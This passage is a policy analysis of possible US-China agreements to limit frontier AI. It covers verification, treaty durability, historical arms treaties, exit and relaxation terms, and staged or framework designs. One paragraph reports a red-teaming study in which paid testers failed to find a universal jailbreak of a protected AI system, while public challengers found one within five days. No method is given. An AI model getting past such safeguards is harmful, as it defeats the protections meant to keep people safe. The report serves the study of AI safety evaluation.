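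Scher expects a legal ban to reduce frontier research substantially even without perfect detection, because most companies, investors and researchers obey the law. He guesses, speculatively, that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. This estimate also depends on humans doing the research. Automated researchers would be easy to copy and much harder to detect, although monitoring them would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring humans.

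More optimistic assessments mostly concern large-scale development. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier models. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control. But this applies especially to AI development that needs thousands of specialized chips, so it does little to address R Street's point about small experiments.

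If negotiators limit only training, they can check most of what matters, but better algorithms will weaken the limit every year. Restricting research as well should keep the limit useful for longer, but inspectors will miss some violations.

### Tariffs, subsidies and other drivers

Some obligations on economic drivers are easier to verify than any of these. Tariffs such as those the United States and China agreed to cut in September are public, and companies pay them at the border. An exporter whose customers still had to pay the old rate would soon find out and complain, so neither government needs inspectors to check that the other has made the cuts.

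A ceiling on subsidies would be much harder to check. Beijing's spending plan for data centers is public, but a government can also help a company with cheap loans, land or electricity, or by placing generous orders. To measure such help, an inspector would have to know what the company would have paid without it. In an economy with many state-owned banks and utilities, there may be no market price to compare against. It could be similarly hard to tell whether the American government was subsidizing a company by paying a high price for military AI services.

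A promise to deliver something is easier to check than a promise not to do something, because the recipient knows whether the delivery has arrived. If the United States promised to license chips for China, or China promised certified models to other countries, the buyers would do the checking. When a country promises not to do something, inspectors who find no violation may have looked in the wrong place. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this uneven burden of proof among the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements.

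How easily a commitment can be verified matters more than whether the agreement is narrow or broad. A tariff cut is easy to verify even though it concerns trade, while a ban on secret research is very hard to verify even though it concerns only AI. Leaving trade out may make a deal simpler to reach, but that does not by itself make the agreement easy to check.

### Whether governments would let inspectors in

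Even verification methods that work may be politically impossible. Chatham House thinks that China cannot accept inspectors with access to model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to sign. American companies would also be unlikely to welcome Chinese officials in their data centers, though Chatham House does not claim that the United States objects to inspectors.

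The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require developers to show all their code and data to the treaty's technical staff before any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing, so either country's inspectors could stop a project by a company from the other. Inspectors could not take away any data, but they could remember what they had read.

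The draft would require a government to admit inspectors for surprise visits to suspected sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each visit would need the approval of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no such right of refusal, although no member has ever used its procedure for surprise inspections. The draft would also allow less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centers, where a rival would probably be most suspicious. In practice, the United States and China would each depend mainly on their own intelligence services to find out what the other was hiding.

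One reply to Chatham House is that Beijing does not reject foreign inspectors on principle. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency conducts inspections in China's civil nuclear sector, alongside Chinese regulators. But a civilian power station is much less sensitive than a frontier model, which companies and armies might both use.

Another reply is that inspectors may not need to see the secrets. An article in Lawfare explains how cryptography could let one country run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct, without revealing the data. A developer could, for example, prove that a training run stayed below a limit while keeping the model's weights secret. This would answer much of China's objection if both sides trusted the hardware, but it would not verify anything about clusters unknown to the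 inspectors.

Chinese and Western researchers are looking for arrangements that the US and Chinese governments might both accept. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 24, 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues discuss three approaches based on oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure. They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. Their cooperation is encouraging, but neither government has endorsed the results.

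How soon an agreement could start depends partly on this dispute. Scher and Thiergart observe that access can often replace technology, because inspectors can count chips or read code today, while secure devices are still being developed. A government that refuses access must wait for the devices, probably for several years. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up their development so that governments that distrust each other can make agreements. If dangerous AI agents arrive as soon as Amodei fears, the devices will come too late for the first agreement, and the two governments will have to admit inspectors or accept limits they cannot fully check.

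## How long an agreement lasts when trade and rivalry are left out

A narrow AI agreement may last only a few years, even if inspectors can check compliance. It may also stay in force for decades while its parties violate it. How long an agreement stays in force is therefore a separate question from how long its parties comply with it.

Restraint can weaken before a treaty ends, and some of it can continue afterward. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is a recent example. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and accused the United States of breaking the treaty, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). The treaty stayed legally in force until it expired this year. Russia has proposed respecting the old limits for one more year, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and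 Kimball, 2026).

The more common problem is that countries stay in an agreement but don't do what it requires on time. By September 2025, only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change had submitted the plans due that February, but the others remained members.

### How scope affects durability

A narrow agreement leaves most of the motives for racing in place, so governments are tempted to defect every year. A government that resists in 2027 may defect in 2030 under a new leader or in a new crisis.

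Parties also shift their competition to whatever the agreement leaves out. A party can then obey every clause and still gain on its rival, until the rival decides the limits no longer protect it.

The balance of power may shift too. China might accept a cap on training when the United States has far more computing power. If Huawei could one day supply all the chips China wanted, China would have more to gain from racing and less reason to stay in the agreement.

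But a narrow scope can also make an agreement last longer, because disputes over tariffs or Taiwan need not affect it. A narrow agreement also has fewer clauses to break. Suppose each clause has a 3% chance of a serious breach in any year, independently of the others. An agreement with three clauses would have no serious breach in 91% of years, and one with 12 clauses in only 69%. This calculation is crude because it ignores that some clauses, such as a promise to share certified models, give a party a reason to stay.

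### The arithmetic of insulation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that an AI deal has a 10% chance each year of failing on its own, and that trade peace between the United States and China has a 30% chance each year of failing. If a trade war has no effect on the AI deal, the deal has a 90% chance of surviving each year and a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of lasting five years.

Under full linkage, a breakdown in either field ends cooperation in both. If the failures are independent, the AI deal has a 63% chance (0.9 × 0.7) of surviving one year and about a 10% chance of surviving five. Linkage also makes trade peace less durable, since on its own it would have had a 17% chance of lasting five years.

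Linkage might make up for this by deterring violations, since a country that cheated would also lose trade. But even if linkage eliminated the AI deal's own failures, the deal would still end whenever trade peace did, in 30% of years. Under these assumptions, linkage can help only if the insulated deal would fail more often than trade peace. If the insulated deal would fail in 40% of years, for example, linkage would have to cut the deal's own failure rate below about 14% to make it last longer.

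The result could change if linkage makes trade peace more stable, because leaders who knew that a tariff war would end the AI deal might take more care to avoid one. For the linked deal to outlast the insulated one, trade peace would have to fail in fewer than 10% of years, the rate at which the insulated deal fails. Halving trade failures to 15% would not be enough, even if nobody ever cheated on the AI deal. If trade failures fell to 5% and the AI deal's own failures to 4%, the linked deal would last slightly longer than the insulated one.

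| Arrangement | AI deal fails on its own, per year | Trade peace fails, per year | Chance that the AI deal lasts five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulated | 10% | 30% | 59% |
| Fully linked | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Fully linked, with perfect deterrence | 0% | 30% | 17% |
| Fully linked, with trade failures halved and perfect deterrence | 0% | 15% | 44% |
| Fully linked, with both much more stable | 4% | 5% | 63% |
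| One trade failure in three ends the AI deal | 10% | 30% | 35% |

Nobody knows the real rates. The current trade truce began only in October 2025, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), so its record is far too short to show how often such truces fail.

Insulation from trade and rivalry is also rarely complete, and the last row of the table allows for this. Trump and Xi reached the Shenzhen understanding days after new chip restrictions, but China had earlier suspended climate talks over a visit to Taiwan.

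Trade peace and the AI deal may not fail independently. A crisis over Taiwan could end both even if they were not linked. Linking them would then do less harm, because the AI deal would have failed in some of those years anyway. But even if an unlinked AI deal failed only in years when trade peace also failed, linking the two would reduce its chance of lasting five years from 59% to 17%.

These percentages also measure only whether an agreement formally remains in force. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a cap on training that is still in force after five years would in effect be 243 times looser.

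### Four arms treaties

Four arms treaties give some idea of how these mechanisms work in practice.

| Treaty | What it limited | What it left out | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty, 1922 | Total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | The number of cruisers; commerce in China, which had its own treaty | Ended in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons | Numerical limits on existing arsenals; regional conflicts | In force, with one disputed withdrawal |
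| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defenses against long-range missiles | Offensive missiles; trade | Ended in 2002 when the United States left |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | Inspections; the wider rivalry | In force, despite large secret violations |

### The Washington naval treaty

In February 1922 five naval powers agreed in Washington to stop competing in capital ships, chiefly battleships. The treaty allowed 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). It also capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers.

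The treaty limited smaller warships such as cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns each, but did not limit how many a navy could build. A race in cruisers soon began, and the powers had to meet again in 1927 and 1930 to deal with it. This is the clearest case of competition moving to what a treaty leaves out, although a race in cruisers was presumably cheaper than one in battleships of up to 35,000 tons.

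The treaty was one part of a wider settlement. On the same day nine governments, including all five naval powers and China, signed the Nine-Power Treaty, promising to respect China's territory and equal commercial opportunity there for all nations. That treaty's only means of enforcement was consultation.

Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and by early 1932 the fighting had spread to Shanghai. Secretary of State Henry Stimson then argued in a public letter that the Washington treaties depended on one another. He wrote that the United States had given up its lead in battleship construction and left Guam and the Philippines without further fortification partly because of the promises about China. The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Consul General at Shanghai (Cunningham)* reproduces the letter.

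If Stimson was right, the commercial and political treaty helped make the naval one possible, which supports a broad approach. But he had a reason to stress the connection, because he wanted to pressure Japan. The United States also did not act on the connection. The naval limits stayed in place for another five years after Japan breached the Nine-Power Treaty. A late 1934 telegram in the State Department records says that Japan had a legal right to leave the naval treaty and had acted illegally in China, but that "we are not dealing with that aspect of the Pacific problem now".

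So treating the two subjects separately prolonged the naval treaty. It is less clear whether this benefited the United States, because the ban on new fortifications in Guam and the Philippines also continued while Japan expanded on the Asian mainland. A lasting limit can help a party that is making gains in areas the limit doesn't cover.

Japan gave notice in December 1934. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito wrote that his government wanted to end the ratio system, which allowed Japan only three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States. Japan proposed a common upper limit instead and argued that advances in ships and aircraft had made the unequal limits unsafe. This objection concerned something the treaty covered, but Japan's ambitions in China, which the naval limits did not address, surely gave it more reason to want a larger fleet.

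R Street's conclusion that the treaty merely reorganized the competition in a way that favored the party willing to defect is too harsh. Without the treaty, Japan would probably have built well beyond three fifths of American battleship strength, and when it left, it did so openly and with two years' notice. The United States would have shown some restraint anyway, though, because Congress refused to fund the navy even up to the treaty's limits.

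The ratio is probably the most important part of this history for AI. A treaty that gave China a smaller allowance of computing power than the United States would invite the same objection, and China would press it harder as its chip industry grew. An equal cap would avoid the objection but require the United States to give up more at the start.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

A country that could shoot down its rival's missiles might feel safe enough to attack first. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 to remain vulnerable to retaliation. Each country could defend two sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*.

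The two governments had disagreed about scope from the start. When the United States proposed limits on missile defenses in 1967, the Soviet Union replied that the talks should include offensive weapons, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. They compromised on a treaty about defenses and an interim agreement on offensive missiles, with a promise to keep negotiating about offensive missiles.

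In a statement on May 9, 1972, the American delegation set a five-year deadline for a fuller agreement on offensive weapons. It said that if the deadline passed without one, American supreme interests could be in jeopardy, and that this would be a basis for leaving the ABM Treaty. The statement is reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972).

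Five years passed without an agreement to limit offensive weapons, and the United States stayed in the treaty. At their joint review in late 1977, the two governments found that the treaty was working and needed no amendment. The lack of those limits mattered a great deal to the arms race, since both countries kept adding warheads. But the treaty survived because both sides still wanted what it gave them.

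The treaty also had a commission in which either government could raise suspected violations. According to the Federation, each time the United States complained, the Soviet Union either stopped the activity or gave information that eased the concern. The commission probably helped the treaty last, and it had nothing to do with how many subjects the treaty covered.

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints his remarks and the diplomatic note, in which the administration said that the Soviet Union no longer existed, that relations with Russia had become cooperative, and that the threat now came from terrorists and "rogue states" with missiles. The treaty ended in June 2002, almost 30 years after it took effect.

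These reasons count against the view that a limit lasts longer when rivalry eases. The treaty survived some of the most hostile years of the Cold War and ended when the two parties were on unusually good terms. The end of the rivalry had removed much of the reason for the limit, and a broader deal between Washington and Moscow would not have stopped third countries from building missiles. An agreement between the United States and China to cap AI could fail in the same way if another country approached the frontier.

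The end of the ABM Treaty also did little immediate damage elsewhere. In *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*, Boese reports that Vladimir Putin called the decision mistaken but said it would not imperil relations with the United States. If the treaty had been part of a package with trade, leaving it might have harmed both countries more. That prospect might have kept the United States in the treaty, or the withdrawal might have ended the whole package.

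### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) combines a narrow prohibition with an economic benefit. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return the treaty recognizes their right to nuclear energy and calls for cooperation in that field. The five recognized nuclear powers also promise to pursue disarmament, but the treaty sets no numerical targets or deadlines.

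By Finke's count, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 190 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and only North Korea has left. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty was possible, unlike the failed Baruch Plan, because the strongest states shared an interest in it. By the time the superpowers negotiated it, each was vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons and both wanted to stop other countries from getting them. They doubt that a similar basis exists for AI until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

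The treaty's parties hold a review conference about every five years, and the last three have failed over political disputes. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference over a Ukrainian nuclear power plant under Russian occupation. Flatoff and Kimball write that at this May's conference, the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

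The treaty remains in force after all three failures, and its parties plan to meet again in 2031. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) finds that states still strongly support the treaty in their speeches but do much less to carry it out. The five nuclear powers disagreed about a great deal at the conference but worked together to remove specific commitments on their own arsenals from the draft.

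Iran may now become the second state to leave the treaty. According to Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*, the lawmakers complain of attacks on nuclear sites, the killing of scientists, spying by inspectors and the denial of the treaty's peaceful benefits. In October, Iran's foreign ministry said the country would meet its obligations as long as it remained a member, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*. By November 23, members of parliament had registered withdrawal bills, according to the Russian magazine Profil.

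The bargain over peaceful use therefore gives states a reason to join and stay, but a state that does not receive the benefit has a grievance it can cite when it leaves. In Iran's case, the attacks probably matter more. The lawmakers also say that inspections helped enemies identify targets, and a government asked to disclose the location of every AI data center might fear the same.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

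No state has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, which has 189 parties and no end date. It has the best record of formal survival of the four treaties. But it did not stop the secret Soviet weapons program, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin later admitted. R Street adds that South Africa and Iraq also had secret programs. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of violations, and Russia accuses the United States.

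The convention's lack of inspectors explains much of this. A state that can cheat in secret has no need to leave and can keep the protection and reputation that come with membership. By contrast, the United States could not have built a national missile defense in secret, and it had to give notice before deploying one.

Counting withdrawals therefore makes poorly verified treaties look more durable than they are. The same would be true of AI agreements. A government would probably have to leave an agreement openly to exceed a verified cap on large training runs, but it could break a ban on algorithmic research for years without leaving.

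Leaving out the wider rivalry may also have contributed, because the Soviet Union still had a strong military motive to cheat. But the convention's history doesn't separate the effect of that motive from that of weak verification.

### Why four cases prove little about scope

These are well-known treaties, chosen because they bear on the argument, and they differ in many ways. Two had unlimited terms and were checked by inspectors or satellites, one had no verification, and one had a fixed minimum term. The ABM Treaty had two parties for most of the time it was in force, while the NPT has 190. Battleships changed slowly compared with AI. Any of these differences could explain why one treaty outlasted another.

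Governments may also settle for a narrow treaty because relations are too bad for a broader one, and those bad relations could shorten the treaty whatever it covers. A list of treaties omits broad packages that were never signed, so the broad treaties on it may have had unusually good prospects. The naval case is hard to classify because its text was narrow but the settlement around it was broad.

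The ABM Treaty lasted a long time without trade measures, but the Montreal Protocol used them and has lost no members. These cases are useful mainly for showing that each mechanism can occur. They are not enough to estimate how much longer an AI agreement would last if negotiators left trade out.

### Terms for leaving

Negotiators have more control over an agreement's exit terms than over the rivalry around it. Finke surveyed nine agreements on arms, climate and the ozone layer and found that none includes criteria for ending the treaty as a whole, such as achieving its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover how a dissatisfied state may leave.

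The NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention require three months' notice of withdrawal, the ABM Treaty required six months, and the Paris Agreement requires a year. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, and notice from any one power ended the treaty for all five.

The ABM Treaty let a party leave if it decided that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Treaty" had jeopardized its supreme interests. Under that wording, a party would have trouble using an unrelated dispute, such as one over farm tariffs, to justify leaving. But each party judges for itself whether the condition is met, so the clause discourages weak excuses mainly by making them embarrassing. North Korea cited hostile American policy when it left the NPT in 2003, and many states still do not recognize its departure.

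An AI agreement with the same wording would be least protected from disputes over the most contentious subject. If it capped computing power, China could plausibly say that new American chip controls were related to the agreement's subject matter.

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from an agreement that caps the computing power used in training. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to match the signatories and starts building a data center. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began could resume larger training runs before the outsider finished. About 70% of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements were longer than four months. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would include no right to withdraw.

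The calculation does less to protect signatories from each other than from an outsider. The naval treaty allowed three years between laying the keel of a replacement battleship and putting it into service, so a state that left could not exploit its freedom immediately. A state leaving an AI cap would already have its chips. It could spend the four-month notice period preparing, then complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 100,000 H100s within hours of the period ending. The other parties would need to prepare just as quickly.

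### When circumstances change

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if a treaty has no exit clause, a party generally cannot leave without everyone's consent, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The United States has signed but not ratified the convention, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Article 62 adds a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A party does not qualify merely because it finds the treaty less useful than it expected.

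Finke thinks the rule might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. But negotiators already worry about this, so a party could hardly claim later that nobody had foreseen it. The negotiators would do better to address it in the agreement.

New chip restrictions would be an even weaker ground for withdrawal. Suppose China accepted a cap on training in an agreement that did not mention export controls, and the United States then tightened those controls. China would have foreseen the risk, because Washington has tightened them repeatedly since 2022, and the cap would still require exactly what it had required before. If the agreement had included a promise about chips, China could claim that the United States had broken it. Omitting export controls makes lawful withdrawal harder, but it also leaves China without a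 legal remedy, and a state without one may prefer to cheat quietly.

The naval treaty offered a milder response to change. A power could call a conference to reconsider the terms if it believed new circumstances had affected its security. The parties also had to meet after eight years to consider new technology, but an AI agreement would need a review much sooner than that.

### Conditions for relaxing the limits

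A limit on AI may also end because it has achieved its purpose. Finke calls any test for raising the limit a relaxation condition, and wants such a test to reflect the real danger, be easy to check, respect national sovereignty and have some precedent. These aims conflict. For example, it is easy to check whether five years have passed, but that is weak evidence that AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is much stronger evidence, but governments would find it harder to agree on whether there had been enough.

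One experiment that Finke describes suggests how easily a safety test could mislead governments into relaxing the limit too soon. Paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected AI system, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. In a later public challenge, several people found such methods within five days.

Counting accidents has other weaknesses. One database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause more incidents. And a year with few incidents under a cap would not prove that larger models were safe.

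Because nobody can yet specify good conditions, Finke would impose the limits first and work out later how to relax them. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

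The plan sensibly allows for how little anyone knows, but it gives a lot of power to whichever party would gain from ending the limits. That party could reject every proposal and then refuse an extension. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected this could also spend the last year preparing for a surge of training. The naval treaty had the opposite default and would have continued after 1936 if no power had given notice. With an end date, a trailing state that had waited five years for access to better chips could demand that access as a condition of renewal, and the parties would have to negotiate over export controls after all.

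## Designs that combine narrow limits with wider talks

Negotiators who cannot settle export controls now can agree on narrower limits and promise to keep discussing the rest. They need to decide which duties bind immediately and what happens to those duties if the wider talks fail.

### Framework conventions

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out aims and general duties and leaves the details to later treaties, called protocols. Villalobos and Maas explain in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that the general duties bind the parties as soon as the convention takes effect, even if they only require a state to "take steps" toward the aims. The convention also creates bodies to continue the work, usually a secretariat and a regular conference of the parties. Normally only parties to the convention can join its protocols, and they don't have to join any.

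*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, outlines such a convention for AI. The convention would begin with little more than shared objectives, principles and a conference of the parties. The paper lists nine possible protocols, including ones on access to AI tools, sharing the economic gains and military AI. Governments would negotiate and sign each protocol separately, so a dispute over sharing gains need not delay the others.

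One proposed design would start with a protocol on public safety, because the harm could be catastrophic and might come soon. The protocol would sort AI systems into four levels of risk. Systems with negligible risk would need no common rules, and those with manageable risk would need a license. More dangerous systems could be built only in a joint international laboratory, and the most dangerous could not be built at all until someone found a way to make them safe enough.

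The joint laboratory shows that a safety protocol can also address economic drivers, since it is meant to remove the competition that leads companies and countries to cut corners. But the United States and China would have to build their most powerful systems together, which is hard to imagine while the United States restricts China's access to chips.

Villalobos and Maas prefer a hybrid agreement, with a wide scope but specific, verifiable duties wherever states already agree. The Basel Convention, for example, set detailed rules for moving hazardous waste across borders and left the harder question of liability to a later protocol.

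Under one proposal for a hybrid AI convention, states could ban some systems from the start, such as highly advanced ones that plan far ahead or might pursue goals their developers did not intend. This seems to overestimate how much states agree. The evidence offered includes United Nations resolutions in favor of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but these don't require anyone to stop building AI systems. In 2026 a hybrid convention could probably include human control over nuclear weapons and perhaps incident reporting, but not a cap on training.

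The main argument for a wide scope is that it could keep rival blocs in one system. Villalobos and Maas warned that the United States and its allies might write safety rules that protected their lead, while China led developing countries in a separate agreement on sharing benefits. A similar split has begun between the United States' Pax Silica group and China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica.

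### How long protocols take

Framework conventions can postpone hard duties for a decade or more. The climate convention took effect in 1994, the Kyoto Protocol in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. One protocol to the biodiversity convention took effect ten years after the convention did, and another after 21 years. An 11-year delay like Kyoto's would be far too long for AI, because the transformer did not exist 11 years ago.

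The ozone treaties were much faster. Governments concluded the Montreal Protocol less than three years after its parent convention, and it took effect within four months of the convention doing so. But companies were already developing substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, two months after governments adopted the convention, and the alarm probably helped.

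The design may not have caused the delays. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose a framework because they are already deadlocked over the details. If so, a single detailed treaty might have taken just as long. A framework could still make matters worse if governments pointed to it as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

Some states also join the convention but not its protocols. The United States ratified the climate convention in 1992 but never ratified Kyoto. Villalobos and Maas would reduce the problem by listing protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates, and by making market access depend on meeting safety standards. The deadlines would help only a little, because parties could negotiate and still not agree.

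The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is stricter and requires a state to accept at least two of its protocols when it joins. An AI convention could similarly admit only states that accepted the safety protocol. Fewer states would join, but all members would be bound by that protocol.

The weapons convention also shows that later progress can be uneven. Its parties added the ban on blinding lasers in 1995. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and still had no protocol on them 11 years later.

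### Two-track summits

Summits are easier to arrange than treaties because they create no legal duties. The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, describe three options for its scope:

1. The governance of advanced AI alone, roughly as at Bletchley.
2. Advanced AI plus its opportunities, such as scientific discovery and fair access.
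3. Advanced AI plus other AI issues, such as misinformation and the future of work, as in Paris.

Focusing the summit on advanced AI makes progress on the technology's risks easier, but some countries may think the summit is only about dangers. The widest scope attracts more participants but could draw the talks into disputes over matters such as social media.

Velasco and colleagues recommend two tracks. In Track 1, countries with leading AI capabilities or relevant expertise would discuss advanced AI with the biggest AI companies. In Track 2, a wider group would discuss how AI could serve the public. A committee of Track 1 members would set the agenda for Track 1, and the host country would choose the topics for Track 2.

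If Track 2 stalled, Track 1 could continue with its own members and agenda. The separation is incomplete, though, because the host would keep the final say over what its summit produced. At the Paris summit, China signed the broad declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. British officials complained that it did not cover security enough, which is some evidence for giving advanced AI its own track. The United States objected partly to regulation itself, and a separate track would not have removed that objection.

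In this debate, "broad" can also mean covering more AI topics. Even the third option does only that, and leaves out tariffs, chips and the rivalry between the United States and China. Track 1 might cover export controls, since its agenda could include "other geostrategic topics". Its 16 suggested members include the Netherlands, home of ASML, but not Taiwan, home of TSMC.

### Agreements in stages

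A staged agreement adds duties over time. Scher and colleagues include a six-stage path to their treaty as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

| Stage | What the United States and China would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Renounce certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals and elections; begin research on verification |
| 2 | Open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance |
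| 3 | Negotiate the limits and test ways to verify how chips are used |
| 4 | Put the full agreement into effect |
| 5 | Use the extra time to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous |
| 6 | Build it safely |

The two governments have done parts of stages 1 and 2. They have an incident channel and two understandings on human control, but have not announced any exchange of data center locations or notice of training runs. The plan has no dates and does not specify what would move the parties from one stage to the next.

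Talks planned in stages can stall after the first stage. Geopolitechs noted a positive tone on both sides after the 2024 Geneva talks, but the next formal round was two years away.

Even so, stages may offer the best chance of reaching limits. Suppose, with invented odds, that each stage has a 70% chance of leading to the next, while negotiating limits immediately has only a 10% chance of success. Once stage 1 is in place, the chance of reaching stage 4 is about 34%. But if each step took a year, the limits would arrive after three years, which is too late if Amodei's forecast is right.

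The order also means that each government would tell the other the location and size of its data centers in stage 2, but would get restraint in return only in stage 4, if at all. A government that does not want limits may also refuse the early stages because it sees that they lead to limits.

An agreement that stopped early would still be useful. A ban on AI attacks against hospitals, for example, protects people even without a cap on training. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Dylan Welch argues that leaders should build channels now because they will need them when the dangers are harder to ignore. If serious limits become possible only after a scare, as McGuire's reading of the Cold War suggests, governments with tested verification methods could act much faster than those starting from nothing.

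The Center for American Progress proposed a simpler kind of staging before the September summit. The two governments would start with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI and expand it over time. The phrase came from China's state broadcaster, which wanted to separate such threats from mere technological competition. Agreeing on a threat would not yet require either government to act on it, but it would identify where limits might come next.

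Each government would want its own advantages to count as competition and its rival's as threats. Washington might call the release of open weights a threat, and Beijing might say the same of American companies' rush to automate research. The September summit produced an incident channel and plans for another meeting, as the Center for American Progress had recommended, but neither government published a definition.

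### Separate talks held in parallel

Governments can also discuss AI, trade and military matters at the same time in separate talks. Each set produces its own commitments, which do not depend on the other talks, so the AI commitments remain in force if the trade talks stall.

Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue of this kind in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find the talks useful.

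In August 2022 China also canceled the maritime meetings that serve as their model, over the same visit to Taiwan that stopped the climate talks, and it did not resume them until 2024. An incident channel that closes for 20 months would be of little use during a crisis. The meetings' narrow scope did not protect them from an unrelated dispute, although it may have made them easier to restart.

Negotiators can discuss separate subjects in the same meeting. Lawder and Slodkowski (2026), in *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier*, report that the September meeting at which Bessent suggested AI incident alerts also covered how to put the Board of Trade into operation. Combining subjects saves time, but a dispute over one can easily disrupt discussion of the other.

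The present arrangement has no forum for AI chips. Such a forum could be useful even if nobody negotiated concessions there. For example, the United States could explain new chip rules 30 days before they took effect, and China could do the same for its controls on minerals. American officials might object that Chinese companies would use the time to stockpile chips.

Technical talks can also attempt too much. Triolo suggested that the AI dialogue could define red lines for cyberattacks, biosecurity, military escalation and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think even this is more than the next phase can deliver.

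### Bill Bishop's Strategic AI Dialogue

Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, has proposed a permanent Strategic AI Dialogue between the two governments. He drafted it with the AI model Astra and doubts that current politics would allow it. Officials would meet every quarter in a neutral country, probably Switzerland, and working groups would continue between meetings.

The proposal's stated scope is narrow. It would cover only risks that both countries are vulnerable to and that neither can manage alone, and would leave the wider technological competition unresolved. But its first agenda includes employment disruption and financial stability as well as nuclear weapons, biological risks and the safety of frontier models. Besides the Treasury, the proposal lists 17 American agencies or groups of agencies that might take part, including the Department of Labor and the Securities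 and Exchange Commission.

The dialogue's long agenda does not make the agreement broad, because the dialogue would impose no duties at first and any later understandings would be "narrowly tailored". Job losses are also mainly a result of AI rather than a reason to build it, since companies would be no less eager to develop AI if nobody expected it to cause unemployment.

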